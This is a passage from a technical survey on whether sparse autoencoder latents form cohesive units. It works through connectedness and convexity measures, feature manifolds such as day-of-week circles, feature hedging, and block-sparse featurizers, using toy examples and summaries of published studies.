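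Barriers are also too common to show on their own that a feature is disjunctive. They occur between vectors from randomly chosen pieces of ordinary text, so we should expect one between a sentence about Socrates and a sentence about Los Angeles whether or not the network treats the two topics as a unit. Comparing that barrier with the barriers between different sentences about Socrates would be more informative. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for such closely related vectors, which may lie along a shared curved surface.

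## Measurements of connectedness, convexity and clustering

A finite sample of activation vectors is a set of separate points, so every measure of its connectedness needs a rule for which points count as joined. The rule usually joins points within a set distance of each other, or joins each point to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours.

### Counting pieces as the linking distance grows

Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and that six texts produce these activation vectors:

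| Vector | Topic of the text | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Socrates | (0, 1) |
| B | Socrates | (1, 1.5) |
| C | Socrates | (2, 1) |
| D | Plumbing | (4, 0) |
| E | Los Angeles | (6, 1) |
| F | Los Angeles | (7, 1) |

A ReLU latent that fires where the second coordinate is above 0.5 will fire on every vector except D. To count the pieces among the other five, we join any two that are at most $r$ apart and raise $r$ from zero:

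- Below 1, there are five pieces.
- At 1, E joins F, which leaves four.
- At about 1.12, B joins both A and C, which leaves two.
- At 4, C joins E, and everything is in one piece.

The count stays at two for longer than at any other number above one, which suggests two clusters.

Persistent homology is a general version of this procedure. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) describes it as growing a ball around every point and recording the radius at which each structure appears and disappears. The longer a structure lasts, the more likely it is to be real. The method also finds loops and hollow spaces, but for counting pieces it is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, which merges two groups as soon as any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. This makes it sensitive to stray points. If one more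 text produced a vector at (4, 1), the two clusters above would merge at a distance of 2 instead of 4.

A more serious problem is that noise in high dimensions can make persistent homology with Euclidean distance miss a circle. Damrich and colleagues placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each coordinate. The noise leaves points that started as neighbours about 2.5 apart, which is more than the circle's diameter, and points on opposite sides about 3.2 apart.

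Damrich and colleagues had more success when they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured how easily a random walk along the links gets from one point to another. They tested this for finding loops and hollow spaces, not for counting pieces. But noise blurs the distances between clusters in the same way, and language models have thousands of dimensions, so a count of pieces based on raw Euclidean distances would need careful checking.

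(Persistent homology of "activations" can also mean something else. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to the neurons that a single input activates and the connections between them. The pieces they found are parts of the network, not clusters of activation vectors.)

### The graph convexity score

Counting pieces uses only the vectors on which a latent fires. The graph convexity score also uses the vectors around them, to check whether a route between two members of a group leaves the group. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, compute it as follows:

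1. Link each activation vector to its $K$ nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They used $K = 10$.
2. Pick two vectors from the same class and find the shortest path between them along the links.
3. Leaving out the two endpoints, calculate the share of vectors on the path that belong to the class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
4. Average the result over many pairs.

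We can apply this to the six vectors above with $K = 2$, treating the five on which the latent fires as the class. The links are A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and E–F.

| Pairs | Shortest path | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–C, E–F | Direct link | 1 |
| A–E, A–F, B–E, B–F | Through C and D | 0.5 |
| C–E, C–F | Through D | 0 |

The average over the ten pairs is 0.6. The latent's activation region is a half-space and therefore convex, so the straight line from C to E stays inside it. But no text produced a vector on that line, and the path has to go through the plumbing text.

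This latent's score of 0.6 is worse than chance, since a class of five vectors chosen at random from the six scores 0.87 on average. The score also depends on which other texts are in the sample. Without the plumbing text, every remaining vector belongs to the class and the score rises to 1, although the gap between the two topics is as wide as before. Graph convexity can therefore miss a gap that no other text fills, but counting pieces would still detect it.

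### Convexity in trained networks

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in five models, each trained on a different type of data. They assigned each input to the class the model predicted, and repeated the measurement with random labels to get a baseline.

| Data | Model | Classes | Baseline graph convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Wrist movements | A network trained on UK Biobank data | 4 | 25% |
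| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% |

Every model scored well above its baseline. Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) generally raised the scores. In the blood-cell model, for example, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after.

They also computed a Euclidean score. For two activation vectors in the same class, they took ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, ran the rest of the network on each, and recorded the percentage it assigned to that class. This score is always 100% in the last layer, because the linear classifier that follows can only produce convex regions. Scores from earlier layers are more informative. In the wrist-movement model, for example, the score was roughly 80% in the first layer they measured.

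Graph convexity was often below 100% even in the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some classes in that layer consist of several disconnected groups, as the five vectors above do inside their half-space.

These results show that networks tend to keep the members of a human category together, but random labels are an easy baseline to beat, even for a disjunction of two tight clusters. Suppose we merged two unrelated, equally common types of blood cell into one class. About half of all pairs would still come from the same type and would score at least as well as before. After fine-tuning, the merged class would therefore score at least about 49%, compared with about 25% for random labels.

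The study also found that convexity before fine-tuning predicted how well the model would later recognise a class. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, as saying that convexity could be a "useful indicator" of a model's potential. In the 2023 version of the study, the correlations were 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, so convexity would account for only about 5% of the variation in recognition accuracy between classes.

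Experiments on speech suggest that convexity depends on what a network is trained to distinguish. *Convexity Based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen, 2024) measured graph convexity for 35 spoken words and 388 speakers. Fine-tuning a model to recognise words raised the convexity of words, in most cases to nearly 100% in later layers, and sharply lowered the convexity of speakers. Fine-tuning it to identify speakers had the opposite effect. Speakers are equally coherent categories in both cases, so a low score may simply mean that the network has organised its activation vectors around something else.

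High convexity doesn't show that a network groups things as people do, either. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) compared six vision models with human judgements about which of three images was the odd one out. They predicted each model's choice from the cosine similarities between its activation vectors. People agreed with each other 67% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

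In the first half of the models' layers, graph convexity and agreement with people rose together. Fine-tuning raised convexity in the last layer by 27 percentage points on average but left average agreement almost unchanged. In BEiT large, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while agreement fell from 37% to 36%. When the researchers took models that had not been fine-tuned and transformed their activation vectors to match human judgements, agreement rose by about 14 points and convexity by only 3.

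### Connected decision regions

A classifier's decision region for a label is the set of all inputs that it gives that label, including inputs that nobody would ever produce. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested whether such regions are connected in CaffeNet, an image classifier. They started with a straight line between two images with the same label. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint back inside by the smallest possible change and repeated this on each half.

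They tried 1,000 pairs of ordinary images and found a path every time. Most of the paths were close to straight, but the regions were not convex. A random blend of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for another classifier's "ship" region, where 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ships stayed inside and chains of such lines connected every pair.

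Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, went on to look for holes. A ring-shaped island is connected, but a loop of rope around its central lake can't shrink to a point without crossing water. Each time, they joined four images with the same label in a loop and tried to fill it with a surface on which every image they checked kept that label. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. On an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill loops around the hole if the hole was large enough for the method's resolution.

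Training seems to make regions easier to fill. In smaller networks, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops when the networks were trained but only 877 of 1,520 when their weights were random. They had to adjust the random networks' outputs because those networks otherwise gave almost every image the same label, so training may not explain the whole difference.

The architecture can also make a region connected. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that a network can produce only connected regions if no hidden layer is wider than the input and certain other conditions hold. In such a network, as with a ReLU latent's half-space, connectedness would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

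Fawzi and colleagues' other experiments are a stronger reason not to treat connectedness as a sign of a natural unit. The researchers took images of other things and of random noise, and altered each just enough to make CaffeNet give it a chosen label. In all 2,000 cases, a path within that label's region still connected the altered image to an ordinary image with the label. The region for "puma" can therefore be connected and still include noise that looks nothing like a puma.

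Their method could be adapted to latents in vision models by searching for a continuous path of images along which a latent keeps firing. This would be more informative than checking the latent's region in activation space, because the layers before the autoencoder can map separate sets of images into one half-space. But the path would consist of artificial images, so it would not show whether the activation vectors from real images form one cluster. Adapting the method to text would be harder, because there is no continuous path from one sentence to another.

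### Lobes of sparse autoencoder features

The best-known study of clusters in sparse autoencoders, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), examined how about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B relate to one another. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped latents that tended to fire together, without using the latents' directions. They call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. One lobe fires mostly on mathematics and code.

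The researchers wanted to know whether latents in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions. They tested this in two ways:

- They clustered the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes. The match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled cluster labels.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. It did better than with random directions by 74 standard deviations.

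These figures are overwhelming evidence that the arrangement is not random, but they don't measure how strong the link is. With thousands of latents, even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from chance.

The study doesn't show whether any single latent is cohesive. Each point in its clusters is the decoder direction of one latent, so a latent for "Socrates or Los Angeles" would be one point, just like a latent for Socrates alone. Testing whether that latent's activations form two groups would require clustering the activation vectors on which it fires.

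Other maps of latents also explore relationships between latents. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped latents from GPT-2 Small by the tokens that occur together near their strong activations. They found families, such as latents for code templates, that clustering by decoder direction did not recover. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) uses ball mapper, a topological method that covers a cloud of points with overlapping balls and links the balls that share points.

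*The Geometry of Concepts* points out that groups of latents can also be interpretable, so single latents may be the wrong scale for finding natural units.

### Cohesion scores for single latents

No published study seems to have applied graph convexity or persistent homology to the activation vectors on which individual latents of a language model fire. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) does show which part of a circle activates each latent, but the circle is made of artificial data.

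The nearest equivalent is a score for latents in vision models, from *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026). Filus and Pokuciński describe each image by the set of latents that fire strongly on it. To score a latent, they take many pairs of images that activate it, divide the number of latents that both images in a pair activate by the number that either activates, and average the results. They expect a latent for birds' wings to score high, because images of wings tend to activate latents for beaks and feathers too.

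Filus and Pokuciński designed this score to avoid a weakness in an earlier one. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate image model to measure how similar a latent's images are. Filus and Pokuciński found that the results depended heavily on which image model was used. The average cosine similarity between images is 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, and latents scored much higher with CLIP. They also measured how widely the vision model's own activation vectors were spread for each latent. Latents that scored higher on the new score had much less spread, with correlations often stronger than −0.9.

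Spread and average similarity measure cohesion, but not the number of separate groups. A latent whose images form two equal groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them, has an average similarity of about 0.5. A single loose group in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 has the same average. Uneven groups are even harder to detect. If 95% of a latent's activations come from coffee and 5% from coffins, the average similarity could still be about 0.9.

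### How to test a latent's activation vectors

A direct test would combine the methods above:

1. Collect several thousand activation vectors on which the latent fires, at all strengths, with no more than one from each document. Otherwise, neighbouring tokens from one passage could form a cluster of their own.
2. Add a fixed number of vectors on which it does not fire, so that every latent has the same baseline.
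3. Count the pieces among the firing vectors as the linking distance grows, and compute graph convexity on the whole sample.
4. Repeat this with Euclidean, cosine and whitened distance, and with a distance based on effects, since these can disagree.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but fires on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about one example, too few to reveal even one cluster, so researchers would have to search deliberately for vectors that make it fire.

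The scores would mean little without controls:

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Shuffle which vectors count as firing | How high the score is if firing has nothing to do with position |
| Choose random half-spaces that contain the same number of vectors | How cohesive the vectors on one side of any flat boundary are |
| Train an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder | How much cohesion arises without a learned dictionary |
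| Merge the firing vectors of two unrelated latents | Whether the test can detect a disjunction at all |

Random half-spaces are a particularly important comparison because they are convex, as every ReLU latent is by construction. If real latents were no more cohesive than random half-spaces, the result would not be evidence that the latents are natural units.

A result from satellite data shows why the frozen decoder is worth including. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained autoencoders on vectors that describe small patches of land. In one dataset, 88% of latents matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, and most matched none. A typical coordinate of the original vectors matched 12. An autoencoder with random decoder directions also had latents that matched few groups, so Benson and colleagues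 attribute the result to sparsity. The low counts are therefore not good evidence that the trained autoencoder found cleaner units, although learning the directions did greatly improve reconstruction.

The merged latents would test the method itself, as the artificial hole did for Swaminathan and Akgün. If merged pairs scored no differently from single latents, a high score could not rule out a disjunction.

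### Why a coherent latent can score low

Suppose a layer has one coordinate for topic, which is 0 for cooking and 10 for law, and another for language, which is 0 for English and 1 for French. A latent for French fires when the language coordinate is above 0.5. French texts about cooking are 10 away from French texts about law, but only 1 away from English texts about cooking. The vectors on which the latent fires therefore form two pieces until the linking distance reaches 10, and the shortest paths between the pieces can easily run through English texts. The latent would look disjunctive even though it tracks a single property with a single direction.

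If the superposition hypothesis is right, most latents will be in this position, because any one feature may contribute only a small part of an activation vector. In the autoencoder from the lobes study, an average of 41 latents fired on each token. The vectors on which a latent fires could therefore be scattered across the layer, grouped by whatever else the texts have in common.

Changing the metric helps in this example. If the four combinations of topic and language are equally common, whitening puts both the two topics and the two languages 2 apart, so topic no longer dominates. A researcher could also compare only texts on the same topic. A latent for French should then form one cluster within cookery and one within law, with the same shift from English to French in both. A latent for "Socrates or Los Angeles" might show no common shift.

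Gaps can also come from the choice of texts. If a latent for temperature fires on descriptions of both warm and scorching weather, but the sample contains nothing about hot days, its vectors may form two clusters that further sampling would join. When a latent's vectors form two clusters, a researcher should therefore look for texts that fall between them before concluding that there are none.

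## Experiments on curved and correlated concepts

Cluster tests on real latents are hard to interpret because nobody knows which features those latents should represent. Some experiments avoid this problem by using data whose structure the researchers designed, or concepts whose structure is known, such as the days of the week, which have a fixed order.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that a language model represents in two or more dimensions. To exclude combinations of simpler features, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that either vary independently (separable), as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together (a mixture), as with a separate dimension for each breed of dog. A plane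 with one axis for Socrates and another for Los Angeles would be a mixture if no text activated both, so the mixture condition amounts to a statistical test for disjunctions.

To find candidates, they took the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped those with high cosine similarity. They then reconstructed activation vectors from one group of latents at a time. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the correct order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

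Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each group came. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around a straight line. The days of the week scored 0.475. An equal mixture of Socrates and Los Angeles would score at least 0.5, because half the points would lie on one axis. This score alone therefore barely distinguishes the circle from a disjunction. In a ranking that also used separability, the three circles came 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups.

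Their interventions are better evidence. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then tested whether the models used the circles:

1. Reduce the activation vectors for the starting day to their five main directions of variation, and fit a map from these to a circle with each day at its own angle.
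2. Take a prompt about one day and move its activation vector to another day's position on the circle.
3. Set everything outside the circle to its average over all the prompts, so that the model can't get the original day from elsewhere.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from the old answer to the new one.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Intervening in the plane the autoencoder found also worked, though slightly less well than using the fitted circle in the layer where they fitted both. But the autoencoder's plane still worked two layers earlier, where the fitted circle had almost no effect.

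The circles are also somewhat continuous. In Mistral, adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its activation vector towards the previous or the next day. But a model that has circles won't necessarily use them for arithmetic. GPT-2 has them too, and it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months correctly, which is about as many as it would get by guessing.

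### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a concept such as hue occupies a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with every angle equally common. An autoencoder could represent this circle with four ReLU latents that act as coordinates, pointing along the positive and negative axes. At angle $\theta$, two of them fire, with strengths $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$, and together they reconstruct the point exactly.

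Alternatively, it could use $n$ JumpReLU latents, which output their pre-activation unchanged when they fire, and point them at evenly spaced spots on the circle. For a point at an angle $t$ from the latent's direction, the pre-activation is $\cos t$, so a threshold of $\cos(\pi/n)$ makes each latent fire on its own arc. With 24 latents, each arc is 15 degrees wide. The squared error at a point is $\sin^2 t$, which averages

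$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

We can compare the two approaches by their training loss, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Dictionary | Latents active at once | Average error | Average total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 axes | 2 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.127 |
| 8 arcs | 1 | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.147 |
| 24 arcs | 1 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.105 |

Covering the circle with arcs is worse with 8 latents but better with 24. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports a similar effect in trained ReLU autoencoders. As the number of latents on a circle rose from 4 to 24, each latent fired on a narrower arc and the loss fell slightly. The loss did not level off until the circle had dozens of latents.

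Each of the 24 latents would do well on tests of cohesion. Its activation region is a half-space, and the occupied part of that region is a single unbroken arc, so the latent is not disjunctive. But turning all 24 latents by 7 degrees would give an equally good dictionary with different arcs. The boundaries between arcs therefore come from the autoencoder, not from how the network represents hue. Both dictionaries cover the same circle, which is a better candidate for a natural unit than any one latent, because a latent can be cohesive and still be an arbitrary piece of the circle.

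This argument is weaker for the days of the week, because their activation vectors form seven clusters. A latent for Monday would have a natural boundary, and a later layer could use it as a unit if its computation depended only on whether the text mentions Monday. But computing which day comes two days after Monday requires the order of the days, which no single latent represents.

### Three ways to represent a manifold

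A circle is an example of a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model each activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds. They say an autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it with only a small error.

They prove that an idealised sparse decoder will do this if, for a manifold spanning $k$ dimensions, exactly $k$ latents span the same dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions is below $1/(2k-1)$. This limit is $1/3$ for a circle, but neighbouring latents in the 24-arc dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.97. A trained encoder may also fall short of the idealised one.

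Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- In shattering, different latents fire on different spots, as the 24 arcs do.
- In compact capture, a few latents act as shared coordinates for the whole manifold.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

They produced all three in artificial data. They built 48 manifolds of eight types, including spheres, Möbius strips and helices, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on this data and varied how many latents could fire at once. With very few active latents, the manifolds shattered. Capture was best with around four, and having more led to dilution. The manifolds were the same each time, so whether a latent covers one spot or a whole manifold can depend on a setting the researcher chose.

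Real autoencoders seem to dilute manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Accuracy levelled off only after they had used many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. Goodfire, the company behind the work, gives temperature as an example in its account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the temperature manifold, and another, for extreme heat, fires at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but neither shows that the latents cover parts of the same scale.

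Some latents for years encode the decade, but others respond to the last digit and so fire on every tenth year. A latent that fired on 1907, 1917 and 1927 would look disjunctive on a timeline, even though those years share a last digit. So a latent that looks disjunctive along one manifold may represent a single property along another.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to recover whole manifolds by grouping latents. They fitted an Ising model, which estimates whether each pair of latents fires together more or less often than expected, after accounting for the other latents. Latents that shatter a manifold rarely fire together, so a strong negative link can also show that two latents belong to the same manifold. In a small test with three latents for each of three manifolds, these links separated the groups clearly, but the cosine similarity of decoder directions did not. Engels and colleagues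 grouped latents by cosine similarity, so their method may have missed some manifolds.

### How manifolds can use up a dictionary

An autoencoder has a limited number of latents, so those it spends on one manifold are unavailable for other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling* treats training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and the autoencoder gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ latents, training should minimise

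$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and a second brings no benefit. A manifold may keep rewarding extra latents, so covering a common manifold more finely can reduce the loss by more than learning a rare feature would.

Suppose that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features that the autoencoder finds grows only as

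$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of its latents represented the manifold.

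These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the range of the paper's rough estimates, but its other experiments suggest that real autoencoders may avoid the problem. The value of $\beta$ comes from spheres on which every point is the same distance from the centre. When this distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension.

A possible reason is that narrow arcs are useful only if the concept always has the same intensity. In the 24-arc example, a latent with a threshold of 0.991 fires on a 15-degree arc of a circle of radius 1. It would never fire on a circle of radius 0.5, and it would fire on an arc of about 120 degrees on a circle of radius 2. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of GPT-2's circles reflects intensity, so the more favourable case may be the realistic one. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, few latents had nearly the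 same direction as another, which is also evidence against very fine tiling. But the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in language models are unknown.

### Combinations of features

Autoencoders can also go wrong when every feature is a single direction, if some features tend to occur together. For example, one might learn "green triangle" instead of "green" and "triangle".

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, tested autoencoders on two pairs of features. Every input contained one feature from each pair, as an object might have one of two colours and one of two shapes. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, placing the two features of each pair at opposite ends of an axis. Autoencoders trained on the compressed inputs mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as "green triangle".

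Readers objected that the diagonals were the correct answer. In the first dataset, the two features in each input always had the same strength, so every activation vector lay on a diagonal and the data contained no sign of the separate features. One of the researchers accepted this objection. In the second dataset, the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, but the sparsity penalty still favours the diagonals, because exact reconstruction needs an average total activation of only about 0.94 with the diagonals, compared with 1 with the original axes. In a third dataset, 75% of the inputs contained just one feature, and the autoencoders found the original features more often, but not reliably. So we can't assume that a feature is a natural unit of the data just because the experimenter generated the data from it.

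An autoencoder can also mix features when it has too few latents to represent them all separately. In one case from *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a single latent had to represent two perpendicular features of length one. The first occurred alone in 30% of inputs and with the second in 10%, and the second never occurred alone. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, its average squared error is 0.10. If it also includes 0.3 of the second feature for each unit of the first, the error falls to about 0.07. Training therefore favors the mixed latent, even with a stronger sparsity penalty.

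When the features instead tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second. When they were independent, it learned the first feature correctly. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly if they were correlated but each could occur alone. If one occurred only with the other, it showed absorption instead of hedging.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the new features, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, this shift was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it exceeded chance even in one with 65,536.

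Even a wide enough autoencoder can mix features if it lets too few latents fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that allowed 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With a limit of 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features. The mixed latents also reconstructed the data better than the true features could under the same limit, with an error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. In a smaller experiment, an autoencoder that started from the true features moved away from them during training when the limit was too low. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that latents match the network's features.

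The effect looks milder in larger simulations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with thousands of known features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. In its experiments, stronger correlations improved reconstruction and made latents only slightly worse at detecting the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version of this data with 16,384 features, and scores an autoencoder by how closely its decoder directions match the true ones and how accurately its latents fire.

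Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, placed 256 features in 64 dimensions and made some of them occur only when another particular feature did. In theory, the best solution merges such pairs, at least when there are only two features. Across 200 training runs, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and no latent met the criterion for a merged pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, and the typical feature's best match among the latents had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7.

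Doubling the training time for one group of runs changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further runs with a standard training method also produced no full recoveries or merges. Plascencia suggests that the crowded data, with about eight features active at once, and the basic ReLU design may explain why the results differ from those of other toy models. A latent in this state is worse than a disjunction of two features, because it corresponds to no short list of features.

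### Sentences with known concepts

The data in these toy models are very unlike a language model's activations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used real language models but still controlled which concepts the data contained. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with a chosen voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." This let them make two concepts correlate, for example by giving most sentences about science a positive sentiment. They trained autoencoders on activation vectors from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for about 380,000 such sentences.

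Most methods became worse at identifying the concepts once the correlation exceeded about 0.5. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, did best overall but also became worse. Most latents tracked no more than one concept, so they would do well on a test of whether a latent responds to one kind of input. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier kept improving substantially until it used at least ten of them.

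Mueller and colleagues got different results from steering. They chose the latent with the most influence on each concept, set it to five times its usual maximum, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. They scored selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the others. For ReLU autoencoders on Gemma, the average was 0.25, so the combined side effects were typically much larger than the intended effect. The average was the same whether the correlation in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so correlated data can't be the main cause of the low selectivity.

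Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the latents don't interfere with each other. But each one still affects several concepts. Some of these side effects may come from the language model, which might associate a fantasy setting with a particular sentiment. Others may come from the high steering strength.

### Block-sparse featurizers

If many concepts are multi-dimensional, an autoencoder could learn small groups of directions instead of single ones. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such methods block-sparse featurizers. In the simplest version, the encoder produces $G$ blocks of $b$ numbers each. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$ and sets the rest to zero. The numbers in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. If a block represented the days of the week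 as a circle, its length would show how strongly a day is present, and its direction would show which day.

Identifying a block also takes less information than identifying its latents separately. Choosing 2 active blocks out of 100 takes about 12 bits. If each block contains three directions, choosing the same 6 directions individually from 300 takes about 40 bits.

Fel and colleagues tested three versions on artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. A block typically explained 93% to 97% of the variance in the shape it matched, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The best possible score was about 99%. The data had the structure that these methods assume, so the results show that the methods work when the assumption holds, but not that it holds in neural networks.

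Fel and colleagues used the vision model DINOv3 as their trained network. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description of its activation vectors, where the description includes which blocks are active, their contents, the remaining error and the dictionary. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used about three. Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve 3D models under a moving artificial sun, so they knew the true brightness of each image. The length of one block closely followed this brightness.

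Their study of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, shows that one block can represent a whole manifold that neurons and latents split into pieces. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at particular angles, and autoencoder latents that detect curves at the angles in between. Each of these fires on a narrow range of angles, like the arcs in the 24-latent dictionary. A single block stayed active at every angle and represented the whole range as one closed loop.

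This loop is more complex than a circle. Fel and colleagues split it into harmonics, circular components that go around once, twice, three times and so on as the curve makes one full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second explains why some neurons respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Such a neuron looks disjunctive in the first harmonic, where the two orientations are on opposite sides of the circle, but in the second they are at the same point, so the neuron responds to one place on the circle.

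Blocks can also be disjunctions. Because the limit applies to the number of active blocks, two unrelated concepts that often occur together could share a block and count as only one active block when both are present. Such a block would use two dimensions, as a circle does, so the number of dimensions can't distinguish them. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multi-dimensional. Applying Engels and colleagues' tests for reducibility to each block would help show how many of these are single concepts rather than combinations.

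## Whether retraining finds the same features

Researchers know the true structure of only a few concepts, such as the days of the week. For other concepts, they can train a second autoencoder on the same network and check whether it learns the same latents. The argument from such comparisons runs roughly as follows:

1. If features are natural units, they exist in the network before anyone trains an autoencoder.
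2. A method that detects them should therefore find the same ones whatever its random starting weights or dictionary size.
3. Autoencoders with different starting weights or sizes learn different latents.
4. So the latents that change from run to run are not natural units.

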